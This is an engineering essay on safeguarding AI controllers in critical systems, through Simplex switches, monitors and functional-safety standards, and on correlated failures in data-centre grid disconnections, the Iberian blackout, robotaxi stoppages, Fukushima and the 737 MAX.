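With 150 kilograms in the vessel, the AI loses control at 172 degrees. With 400 kilograms, the limit is 147, which is below the reactor's normal temperature of 150, so the AI must never let that much build up. With 600 kilograms, a reactor running at its normal 150 degrees would reach 210 even if the feed closed at once. A trip that measured only temperature would act too late to prevent that accident.

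An ordinary shutdown stops production, but a Simplex switch acts earlier and can return control to the AI once conditions improve. The switch therefore works best as an addition to the conventional trip. Its guarantee also depends on the engineer's model of the reactor. For example, no gauge measures m directly, so the engineer has to estimate it, and a bad estimate makes the switch act at the wrong point. Adding more margin helps, but every extra degree narrows the range in which the AI can operate.

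### Letting the simple controller use the AI's output

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), including Sha, try to reduce that loss of range for self-driving cars. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar program checks for obstacles that the AI has missed. Geometry guarantees that the program will detect an object at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings.

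This guarantee limits how fast the car can travel. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the program would always find an object 0.7 metres high within 50 metres. A car braking hard from 62 mph needs 48 metres to stop, so it could travel at slightly less than 62 mph, to allow for processing time.

Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and it often brakes for obstacles that aren't in the car's lane. Synergistic Simplex adds links in both directions between the safety program and the AI. When the safety program rejects the AI's plan, it first sends the AI the obstacle's position and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes if it doesn't.

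The safety program uses the AI's lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a safety program from depending on unverified AI output like this. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable if the output comes from a function that neither feeds into the AI's obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the function fed into the detector, one fault could mislead both the detector and the program checking it.

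The researchers tested the lane link in a driving simulator, in scenes where the AI failed to detect a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the AI alone crashed in all ten runs, and both Simplex designs stopped in time in all ten. When it was in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in one of ten runs, and the new design completed it in seven. In a separate simulator, replanning let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. The researchers haven't yet tested both links together in one driving system.

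The safety claim rests on a proof, so its assumptions matter more than the small number of test runs. The proof assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away and that all sensors work. The tests also assumed that the AI's lane detection was correct. This assumption deserves the most attention because a wrong lane boundary can place an obstacle outside the car's lane and cancel the braking.

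Bansal and colleagues respond that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. This is true, but their own fault model shows that the link adds risk. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault by itself leads to unsafe behaviour, f₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault spreads to the safety program. If both AI functions are faulty, the chance of unsafe behaviour is

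- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety program.

With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, these come to 0.10, about 0.51 and 0.91. The paper describes the added risk as marginal, but that depends on how often both functions fail together. They could do so more often than the word "independent" suggests, because the paper uses it to mean only that neither function feeds the other. In the tested car, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a single confusing scene could make both wrong.

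### How tightly to restrict the AI

Simplex works well when engineers can calculate which states are recoverable. Adelard's study considers the more general case, in which a conventional system monitors an AI whose task may be too complicated for that calculation. It describes three kinds of monitor:

- An environment monitor checks that the AI's inputs are within the conditions it was built for.
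- A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of trouble.
- A behaviour monitor checks that its outputs stay within bounds that engineers know to be safe.

For the reactor, a behaviour monitor could be as simple as a limit on how far the AI may open the feed valve. Environment monitors are harder to build. Checking that a temperature is within range is easy, but checking that a camera image resembles the training images usually takes another trained model, which is hard to verify for the same reasons as the AI itself. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such models to detect unfamiliar inputs. Health monitors have the same weakness, because they usually depend on the AI's own numbers. It is sometimes easier to control the environment than to monitor it, for example by installing lamps so that a camera always has enough light.

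The study then divides the system's possible conditions into overlapping regions, including a safe region where nothing hazardous happens and an effective region where the AI does its job well. The operational envelope, where the plant is meant to run, should lie inside both. A monitor has to intervene when the system leaves either region, preferably before it leaves the safe one. In practice the effective region may contain holes, as with the model that trips at 201 and 240 degrees but not at 230.

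Recovery is also difficult because engineers usually choose AI when no conventional program can do the job, so they seldom have one to take over. Adelard expects most systems to hand over to a person instead. That is reasonable when the person has half an hour to respond, but a reactor that overheats in two minutes needs a monitor that can shut it down without human help.

The study's most useful point is that tight limits make an AI easier to monitor but also remove the reasons for using one. Suppose the managers bought the AI because running the reactor at 165 degrees instead of 150 would produce more. If the monitor holds the temperature between 148 and 152, the reactor is safe, but an ordinary controller could do the same job for less. Adelard observes that a random number generator would also be safe if every output within its limits were safe. To justify using an AI, the managers must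 therefore show both that the limits work and that the AI does better within them than something simpler would.

A monitor can be less restrictive if it checks a proposed action before the plant carries it out. For example, it could simulate the AI's feed settings for the next hour and reject any that overheat the reactor. An AI that makes many bad proposals could then still be useful, provided the simulation is accurate and there is time to run it.

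### What the rules allow

The current edition of IEC 61508, the second, has no settled route to compliance for a trained model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), notes that mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology using existing standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but known extra methods can make up the difference. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. The report also grades uses of AI by how much they affect the system, so the same model can be acceptable for one use but not another.

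The technical specification TS 22440 is meant to supply requirements. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the scope of its second part includes both AI inside a safety function and conventional protection around an AI system. The third part, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. In announcing a talk, the functional-safety consultancy exida acknowledges that the work is taking longer than first expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task at all.

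The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on that specification. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft of Part 1 covers class I software directly and class II software in combination with TS 22440. It gives no route for class III software, although engineers can still assign a safety integrity level to the hardware that runs it. The draft of Part 2 introduces requirements on common-cause failures. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

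Until then, IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) advises developers to use alternative safety arguments, because the usual methods don't fit. A plant that keeps AI out of its trip avoids most of this difficulty, because an assessor can judge the trip by the existing rules.

CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance in December 2025 that advises against letting language models make safety decisions. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information.

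The advice covers "AI such as LLMs", so it is unclear how far it extends beyond language models. The same document notes elsewhere, without objection, that some modern controllers run small predictive models for tasks that include maintaining a known safe state. The sensible reading is that a language model should not decide whether to shut down a reactor, and that using a small numerical model for that decision would need separate justification.

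The agencies also recommend limiting AI's control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice suits an AI that adjusts set points during the day. When a response must happen within seconds, a person would be too slow, and only conventional protection can provide the safeguard.

American nuclear rules address shared software failures more directly, although they were written for conventional digital systems. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told applicants to analyse what would happen if a common-mode failure disabled their digital protection during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or a different function that would also protect the reactor.

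The commission relaxed this in May 2023, in decision SRM-SECY-22-0076. A plant may now use other design or preventive measures if it can show they are adequate, with stronger justification for failures that pose more risk. It must still provide a diverse backup when a possible common-cause failure is risk-significant and the other measures fall short. The backup can be automatic or manual if it acts in time, and it doesn't have to be safety-grade if it is good enough for the job. Separately, the control room must have displays and manual controls for the critical safety functions, independent of the digital system and diverse from it.

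A plant that put a neural network in all its protection channels would find the relaxation hard to use, because the other measures mostly involve showing that the software is simple enough, or well enough tested, to make a shared fault very unlikely. Given their doubts about testing AI, the regulators would probably reject that argument and require the diverse backup.

### Hazards that only the AI can detect

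Keeping AI out of protection altogether also has a cost. Suppose one overheating in a hundred begins with a chemical decomposition that the thermometer registers too late, and that a model reading several signals together could detect in time. The conventional trip misses all of these, so its real failure probability is

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) = 0.011,

eleven times the figure the managers have been using. If the AI detects nine in ten decompositions, as well as nine in ten of everything else, adding it as an extra trigger brings the total down to 0.0011. That saves about 1 unit a year. The AI could then afford a false shutdown every ten years, which is far more achievable than one in 111.

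Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, thinks this kind of argument may eventually reverse the burden of proof. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, he writes that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took that risk, but that engineers might one day have to defend not using it.

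Separation only has to work in one direction. The AI may start a shutdown, but it must not be able to prevent one. The reactor then gains protection against whatever the AI can detect and keeps all the protection the conventional trip already provided.

This answer is weaker for cars, where an unnecessary stop can injure people. Car engineers therefore have a safety reason to let the AI hold back a simple brake, so the lane link in Synergistic Simplex is worth studying despite its assumptions.

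It is also hard to know whether the AI would detect the decompositions. To support a claim that it detects nine in ten, the 29 failure-free demands would all have to be decompositions, and real ones are so rare that the engineers would have to simulate them. If they understand the decomposition well enough to do that, they may also be able to build a conventional trip for it, perhaps one that acts on how fast the pressure rises. The AI could still help if it were connected only to an alarm. It could flag unusual patterns for the engineers to investigate, and they could add a conventional trip for each pattern that turned out to be dangerous.

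## Preventing many units from responding at once

Keeping the AI from blocking a trip protects each of the twelve hypothetical reactors, but if all twelve tripped at once, they would still overload the flare they share. To prevent that, engineers need to know how many units could respond to one event and how large a simultaneous response the shared equipment or staff could handle.

### A hundred data centres and one voltage dip

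Suppose a region has 100 data centres that each draw 30 MW, or 3,000 MW in all. A short circuit on a power line makes the voltage dip. Each site has a 30% chance of disconnecting from the grid and switching to its own batteries and generators, which keeps its computers running. But a grid has to match generation to demand from second to second, so a sudden loss of demand pushes up both frequency and voltage.

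If the sites respond independently, 30 of them disconnect on average, and the grid loses 900 MW. The standard deviation is

30 × √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 137 MW,

so the loss exceeds about 1,325 MW only about once in a thousand disturbances.

If instead every site uses the same equipment and settings and is exposed to the same dip, either all of them disconnect or none do. The grid loses 3,000 MW in three disturbances out of ten and nothing in the other seven. The average loss is still 900 MW, so the two regions would look the same in a calculation based on averages.

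Real sites fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two sites' responses, the standard deviation becomes

30 × √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 + 99ρ)).

The table assumes that the grid can safely absorb a sudden loss of 1,500 MW. The middle row also assumes that the chance of disconnecting varies between disturbances according to a beta distribution, a common choice for this kind of problem.

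| Correlation, ρ | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing more than 1,500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 MW | 137 MW | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 900 MW | 454 MW | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 900 MW | 1,375 MW | 3 in 10 |

Even a weak correlation between sites causes most of the harm that a strong one would. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a deep voltage dip makes every nearby site more likely to disconnect, whatever equipment it uses. Testing each site separately can confirm its 0.3 probability of disconnecting but can't measure ρ, the correlation between sites.

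### Virginia, 2024 to 2026

Northern Virginia has an unusually dense cluster of data centres. Many of them run AI, but the equipment that disconnects them from the grid is conventional, and its settings are simple rules about voltage and time.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, explains what followed. Automatic switches tried three times from each end to put the line back into service, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The line's protection cleared each one properly, the longest in 66 milliseconds. During the short circuits, nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

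About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres that had disconnected themselves rather than being disconnected by the utility's equipment. How long they stayed off the grid depended on their backup systems. A typical battery system takes over during a voltage dip and returns the site to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. A rotary system, which uses a flywheel until a diesel engine starts, usually keeps the site on backup power until someone reconnects it manually.

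Some sites also had a control scheme that counted voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it moved the site to backup power until a person reconnected it. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Frequency rose only slightly, from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz, but voltage reached 7% above nominal. Operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting the voltage.

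The counting rule makes sense for one building, because repeated dips may mean that worse is coming. The line's repeated attempts to reconnect also make sense, because many faults clear themselves. Together, they caused the data centres to disconnect from the grid. A small change might have prevented this. By NERC's timings, if the controls had waited another 45 seconds before the second round of attempts and kept the later intervals the same, no 60-second period would have contained three dips. However, power on that line would have taken longer to return after temporary faults.

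Another 1,500 MW or so disconnected in the same area on 17 February 2025. According to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, the largest loss came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service, and 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect.

Dominion, the local utility, put the total at about 3,800 MW, and demand across PJM fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, so some sites may have returned between them, or the preliminary figures may be slightly off. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

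The second wave matters more than its size suggests because it was triggered by the first wave's response, not by the broken line. Each 100 MW that disconnected in the first wave caused about 37 MW more to disconnect. If every wave had the same effect on the next, the total would approach 1.6 times the first wave. If each wave caused another at least as large, the waves would continue until no sensitive sites remained connected.

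People who work on these systems disagree about the cause. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, says the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, blames a lack of coordination. He argues that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus without setting some sites to wait longer than others, even though no individual setting was wrong.

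The evidence from 2024 favours Savalia, since most of the lasting loss came at the third dip. The evidence from 2026 favours Bernabeu more, because nearly 3,000 MW disconnected after what both men describe as a single fault, which a rule that counts dips could hardly explain. Savalia's point about copied designs still helps explain why so many sites disconnected at once.

### What the American rules require so far

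NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest tier, on 4 May 2026, with replies due by 3 August. A NERC briefing (2026) describes the alert as an interim measure while the organisation writes binding standards. The alert covers how grid companies model, monitor and commission large computing sites, and how they coordinate protection with those sites. Data centres were not registered with NERC, so its standards did not yet bind them.

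Officials issued the alert partly because grid planners had no good way to estimate anything like ρ. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data centres. For 77% of that load, grid models could not predict how the sites would behave in a disturbance.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, assumes the worst when information is missing. According to POWER Magazine, ERCOT's guidance tells planners to model a site with doubtful settings as disconnecting whenever voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and not reconnecting during the simulation. An owner who can document better performance gets credit for it. This is a sensible default for any fleet whose behaviour nobody has measured, including one run by AI.

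On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file a first set of standards by 31 December and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027 (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC (2026) drafted three new standards. One covers interconnection studies and modelling data, another operating data and communications, and the third protection coordination and disturbance monitoring.

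The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards become enforceable only if FERC approves them.

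The first standards will not set the minimum voltage or frequency disturbance that a site must stay connected through. PJM expects NERC to add those requirements in 2027, and Texas already has them. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that a draft NERC white paper recommends the Texas rules, which also control how large loads return, as the baseline for the rest of the continent.

On 16 November, PJM filed proposed rules that would require sites of 50 MW or more to ride through disturbances from 16 January 2027 if FERC accepts them (PJM, 2026). Existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves around 10,000 MW of such sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. PJM says the July event would have had less impact if the sites had been following the proposed rules.

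None of the 100 data centres in the example would meet either 50 MW threshold unless several shared a connection, yet together they can remove 3,000 MW. An earlier NERC draft would have covered all of them by registering sites of 20 MW or more. A higher threshold spares smaller companies the expense of modelling and testing, and large sites may account for most of the real load. But a size threshold for individual units can't guarantee a limit on the combined effect of many smaller ones.

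### When the cascade did not stop

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power. The blackout involved conventional generators and protection systems, and it shows what can happen when each response worsens the original problem.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout in its final report of March 2026 to several interacting causes. These included oscillations in the grid, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how plants regulated voltage, and rapid disconnections of generators. (Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it strongly affects voltage. Equipment that absorbs it holds voltage down.)

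Voltage was already high just after 12:30. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off about 355 MW of generation. More solar and wind plants disconnected over about the next 20 seconds, bringing the total loss to more than 2,000 MW. Disconnecting protected these plants from overvoltage, but some had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage for the plants still connected.

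Losing so much generation also made the frequency fall, so automatic systems cut off customers, the standard response to a shortage of power. This helped with frequency but worsened the voltage problem that had started the cascade, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power instead of absorbing it, which tends to raise voltage. The load shedding came only seconds before the grid collapsed and could not prevent the collapse.

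A generator owner could reasonably argue that the grid operator should have kept the voltage within limits. The operator could answer that generators should have absorbed more reactive power and stayed connected longer. Spain's government gave some support to both arguments in June 2025, when it found that the system had too little voltage control and that some plants appeared to have disconnected improperly.

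In the blackout of Spain and Portugal, protective responses turned a voltage problem into a much larger one within seconds. Automatic disconnection was not the only cause, and staying connected might not have prevented the blackout. Engineers who design safety responses for a group of units should therefore simulate them together and check every quantity each response affects. For example, a test of load shedding that tracked only frequency would have shown only its benefits.

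### Robotaxis that stop together

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. Normally, the car waits only a short time for a reply. That evening, cars across the city sent requests at once, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

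Waymo gave this explanation a few days later and said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. The cars could therefore usually handle a dark signal, but their failure rate can't be calculated without a count of those that got stuck. The company's account establishes that delayed confirmations contributed to the congestion, but not how much, since the outage had slowed human drivers too.

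A backlog can form quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 500 moving cars and 15 remote workers, and that each request takes a worker one minute. If each car sends one request an hour, about eight workers are busy at a time. If an outage triples the rate, the cars send 25 requests a minute but the workers can answer only 15, so the backlog grows by 10 requests a minute.

The queue grows until about 200 cars are waiting. It stops growing then because waiting cars send no new requests, so the remaining 300 send just 15 a minute. Each request then takes about 13 minutes. The workers are answering as many requests as they can, but two-fifths of the fleet is standing still.

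The company could employ 25 workers at all times, although most would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could instead reduce requests to fewer than 1.8 per moving car per hour, which 15 workers could handle. Waymo chose the second approach. It said it would send its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures. Humans will therefore check fewer crossings, including a few where a check might have prevented a mistake.

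At least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some with passengers inside. Police initially attributed the stoppage to a system malfunction. So many cars stopping at about the same time strongly suggests a shared cause, but a system malfunction could mean a failed server, a lost network connection or a fault in the software on every car.

Each possible cause has a different remedy. A second server would help in the first case but not in the last. The remedy also depends on whether the cars lost the ability to drive or followed a rule to stop when they lost contact with a central system. If they followed a rule, it might have worked in every car, and engineers would need to change it as well as repair the connection.

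The two incidents are useful to compare because the shared weakness in San Francisco was a group of people, the remote workers who help the cars. They can make up for the software's mistakes only while few cars need them at once. An engineer who counts remote help as an independent safeguard should calculate how many cars it can handle during the event most likely to make them all need it. Stopping may be the right fallback for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred stopped cars can block ambulances and recovery crews.

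### Losing a shared AI service

Many companies rent AI models that run on another company's computers. If several plants use the same remote model to detect overheatings, an outage removes that detector from all of them at once. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. Even if outages occur at random, they add about 0.001 to the chance that the AI misses an overheating, which is roughly the failure probability calculated earlier for the two conventional channels together. Outages may also be more likely during overheatings, since a regional power failure could stop both the cooling pumps and the connection to the AI.

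Adding a second AI provider may help less than it appears to. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many companies, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Competing developers run the two services, but users reached both through Cloudflare. Even when the second provider stays available, it may not have the capacity to serve every customer who switches to it in the same minute.

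Providers can also withdraw a service deliberately. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes programming software, said that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. Programmers could choose another model, but a plant would need far longer to test a replacement detector. If the provider instead substituted a newer version without telling the plant, the service would continue, but the plant's earlier tests would not apply to the new model.

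Powers to shut off AI systems, proposed in the United States in 2026, would create another way to lose the service. Someone may need to stop a dangerous model quickly, but an order to stop one widely used model could also disable safety functions at sites unrelated to the danger.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, addressed this conflict. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

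Lawmakers could exempt safety functions from a shut-off or require a warning period. Either would protect plants that depend on the model, but a dangerous model might then keep running where it could do the most physical harm. It would be better for plants to be able to cope with losing the model without notice. The authorities could then shut the model off quickly and would have less reason to hesitate.

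For a safety function that uses a remote AI, this means:

- The local controller detects a lost service, and also a changed model, before the time available for the response runs out.
- Equipment on the site can reach the safe state and hold it for as long as the outage lasts.
- The fallback has enough capacity for every affected unit at once, including any staff, flare or backup power they share.
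- The owner tests the fallback by disconnecting the service on purpose, first for one unit and then for a group.

A plant that uses the AI only as an extra trigger already meets most of these conditions, because the conventional trip still works. A robotaxi that needs a remote model to choose where to pull over does not, so it needs a simpler onboard planner that can at least clear an intersection.

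### Choosing a remedy

The remedies all reduce simultaneous responses by asking individual units to accept something worse. The table compares what they would cost the owners.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost to the individual unit | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding through | Units tolerate brief disturbances | More exposure to bad voltage or uncertain conditions | A disturbance that lasts longer than the equipment can tolerate |
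| Staggered thresholds and delays | Fewer units respond at the same moment | Some units must wait longer or leave sooner than they would choose | A disturbance severe or long enough to trigger every group |
| Local fallback without remote help | Losing a server or network doesn't stop the fleet | More equipment on each unit, and fewer human checks | A situation that the simpler fallback can't handle |
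| Staffing for peaks | People can answer many units at once | Wages for people who are usually idle | An event that affects more units than the company planned for |
| Controlled reconnection | Units return gradually | A longer time on backup power or out of service | Equipment that can't stay on its fallback long enough |

Riding through a disturbance should usually be the first option when the disturbance is brief and harmless, since it prevents the response altogether. The Virginia faults of 2024 each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the batteries could power the computers for much longer. However, POWER Magazine reports that enabling ride-through can require new firmware, fault recorders and tests that raise and lower the voltage by 10% while the computers run. Some existing sites can't ride through disturbances without a redesign that would take years.

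The owners also bear those costs while everyone on the grid shares the benefit. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told SAN that the guidance should reflect what the equipment can do and shouldn't single out one industry. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because wind and solar plants had the same problem. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019, and Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually followed. Voluntary action is likely to fall short here too, because a data centre that rides through a fault while its neighbours disconnect gains very little from its investment.

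Staggering works best when the disturbance often ends by itself. The 100 sites could be divided into four groups of 25, with each group waiting longer than the one before it to disconnect. If the voltage recovers after two groups have disconnected, the grid loses at most 1,500 MW instead of 3,000. The groups should take turns going first so that the same owners don't always bear the interruptions.

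The reactors can't wait as long. Suppose there are twelve, each takes five minutes to vent and can safely wait ten minutes before it starts, and they share a flare that can take three at a time. Three can start immediately, three more after five minutes, and another three after ten, but the last three would have to wait fifteen minutes, which is too long. Staggering alone can't protect this site, but it would reduce the flare capacity needed from twelve reactors at a time to four, since groups of four could all start within ten minutes.

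A central computer could assign the order during each emergency, perhaps with an AI estimating which reactor is most urgent. That would use the flare more efficiently, but a fault in the computer could hold back every reactor. It is safer to give each reactor a preset delay that it follows by itself, and to allow the computer only to shorten that delay when the flare has room. A reactor that reaches its own temperature limit should still be able to end its wait early, although enough reactors doing so together would overload the flare again.

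Reconnection needs the same planning, because a recovery signal reaches every unit too. If all 100 data centres return five minutes after the voltage recovers, the grid has to supply another 3,000 MW at once. If each chooses a random moment within half an hour, the average increase is 100 MW a minute. This works only if the sites choose independently, because copies of one program that start from the same random seed would all choose the same moment.

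## Showing operators what the automation is doing

Suppose the twelve reactors have preset venting delays, and an operator sees one overheating with its vent shut. The automation may be delaying the vent to avoid overloading the flare, or the vent valve may have jammed. If the two look the same on the screen, the operator may open the vent by hand and overload the flare, or may keep waiting for a jammed valve to open.

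Whenever automation acts, an operator needs to be able to tell five things within seconds:

- that it has acted, and when
- what evidence it acted on
- what it will do next
- whether the action worked
- what its sensors cannot measure.

Designers sometimes display the command instead of the result. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-room lamp went out when the controls sent a relief valve the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, and it kept releasing cooling water for more than two hours before anyone shut off the line.

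The accidents at Fukushima and on the Boeing 737 MAX show what happens when operators lack most of this information. Neither involved AI, but the lessons still apply because the trouble came from what the operators couldn't find out, and a trained model would have been harder to understand than the simple logic in both cases.

### Fukushima's isolation condenser

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, which could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes in a tank of water, condensed and ran back by gravity. The water in the tank boiled, and its steam escaped through a vent to the outside. Operators controlled the condensers by opening and closing valves.

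The IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events* gives the timing. On 11 March 2011 both condensers started automatically at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake. They cooled the reactor so fast that the operators stopped them at 15:03 to stay within a limit of 55°C an hour. The operators then used one condenser, opening and closing a single valve to control the pressure. They last closed it at about 15:34. The main tsunami wave arrived two minutes later, and the unit soon lost all power, including the battery supply for the control-room indicators.

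*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's report, explains why losing battery power made the condenser valves start to close. A broken condenser pipe would release radioactive steam, so a circuit checked for breaks by comparing the pressures on the inside and outside of a pipe bend. When it detected a break, it interrupted an electric current, which made motors close every open valve. A dead battery interrupts the same current, so when the flood cut battery power, the system responded as if a pipe had burst and began shutting off the condensers.

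The inquiry calls this arrangement a "failsafe function", which was the designers' term. Closing the valves was safe for a reactor that had a broken pipe and other ways to stay cool, but it was close to the worst possible response for one with intact pipes and no power.

Each valve moved only as far as its motor's own power supply allowed. The outer valves on the condenser in use closed completely, but investigators still disagree about the inner ones. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that they were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on. TEPCO, the plant's owner, concluded that they had not fully closed but could not determine how far open they were. In the IAEA timeline, they stayed open.

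The operators had already closed one valve themselves, so cooling had stopped before the logic acted. The automatic closure made cooling harder to restart, because reopening that one valve was no longer enough. Nothing in the darkened control room showed that the automatic closure had happened.

There were some clues that the condenser was not cooling the reactor. At 16:42 the water-level gauge came back for a while and showed about 2.5 metres of water above the fuel. Fourteen minutes later, the level had dropped below the bottom of the scale, at 1.9 metres. At that rate the water would reach the fuel in another 45 minutes. At 17:15 the site's technical staff estimated that it would take one hour.

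At 18:18 some indicator lamps came back on and showed that both outer valves were closed. An operator opened them, somebody saw steam coming from the vent, and the control room reported to the site's emergency centre that the condenser was working. The steam stopped within minutes. The operators suspected that the inner valves were closed or that the tank had run dry, and they closed one of the outer valves again at 18:25.

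The emergency centre's large screens, which normally showed the plant's readings and valve positions, had also lost power, so the staff relied on telephone calls. The government inquiry found that news of the 18:25 closure never properly reached the people in charge. They continued to believe that the condenser was running until shortly before midnight, when a high containment pressure reading made the site superintendent doubt it.

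If the staff had known the truth at 18:25, they would have had a strong reason to hurry with other ways of getting water into the reactor, which they had begun to investigate at 17:12. Knowing would not have restored the power, however. Their only evidence of success was a puff of steam, which could just as well have come from a condenser that was about to stop.

A better screen would have gone dark too, so a plant needs some indication that works without power, such as a mechanical gauge on the equipment itself. It also needs a rule for what operators should assume when they have no such indication. At Unit 1, the cautious rule would have been to assume that cooling had stopped until somebody confirmed otherwise.

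### The 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, the pilots had power and working screens. They had no information about the function that was moving the tail.

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to the 737 MAX so that it would handle like older 737s when its nose was high. If the angle of attack was too large while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot let go if the angle reading was still high. MCAS took that reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

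On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT (2019), the contributing factors included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its absence from the pilots' manuals and training.

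The bad reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for almost the whole flight, along with alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed. The crew got no alert about the stabiliser. Another alert could have warned them that the two angle sensors' readings differed, but Boeing had mistakenly made it work only on aircraft with an optional display. The crew could see the trim wheel turning beside their knees, but it also turns by itself in normal flight, so the movement alone didn't indicate a fault.

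The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, turned off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. They didn't know that the automated function moving the stabiliser existed, which made its behaviour hard to report. Their maintenance log entry mentioned the airspeed and altitude alerts but not the stabiliser movements or the shaking column, so the engineers tested the wrong things.

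In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had judged this hazard. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it with the controls, and use a memorised procedure if it continued. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it, so the test pilots faced only one of the several symptoms that the Lion Air pilots faced at once. The Board found that the crews of both accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight had not responded as Boeing assumed.

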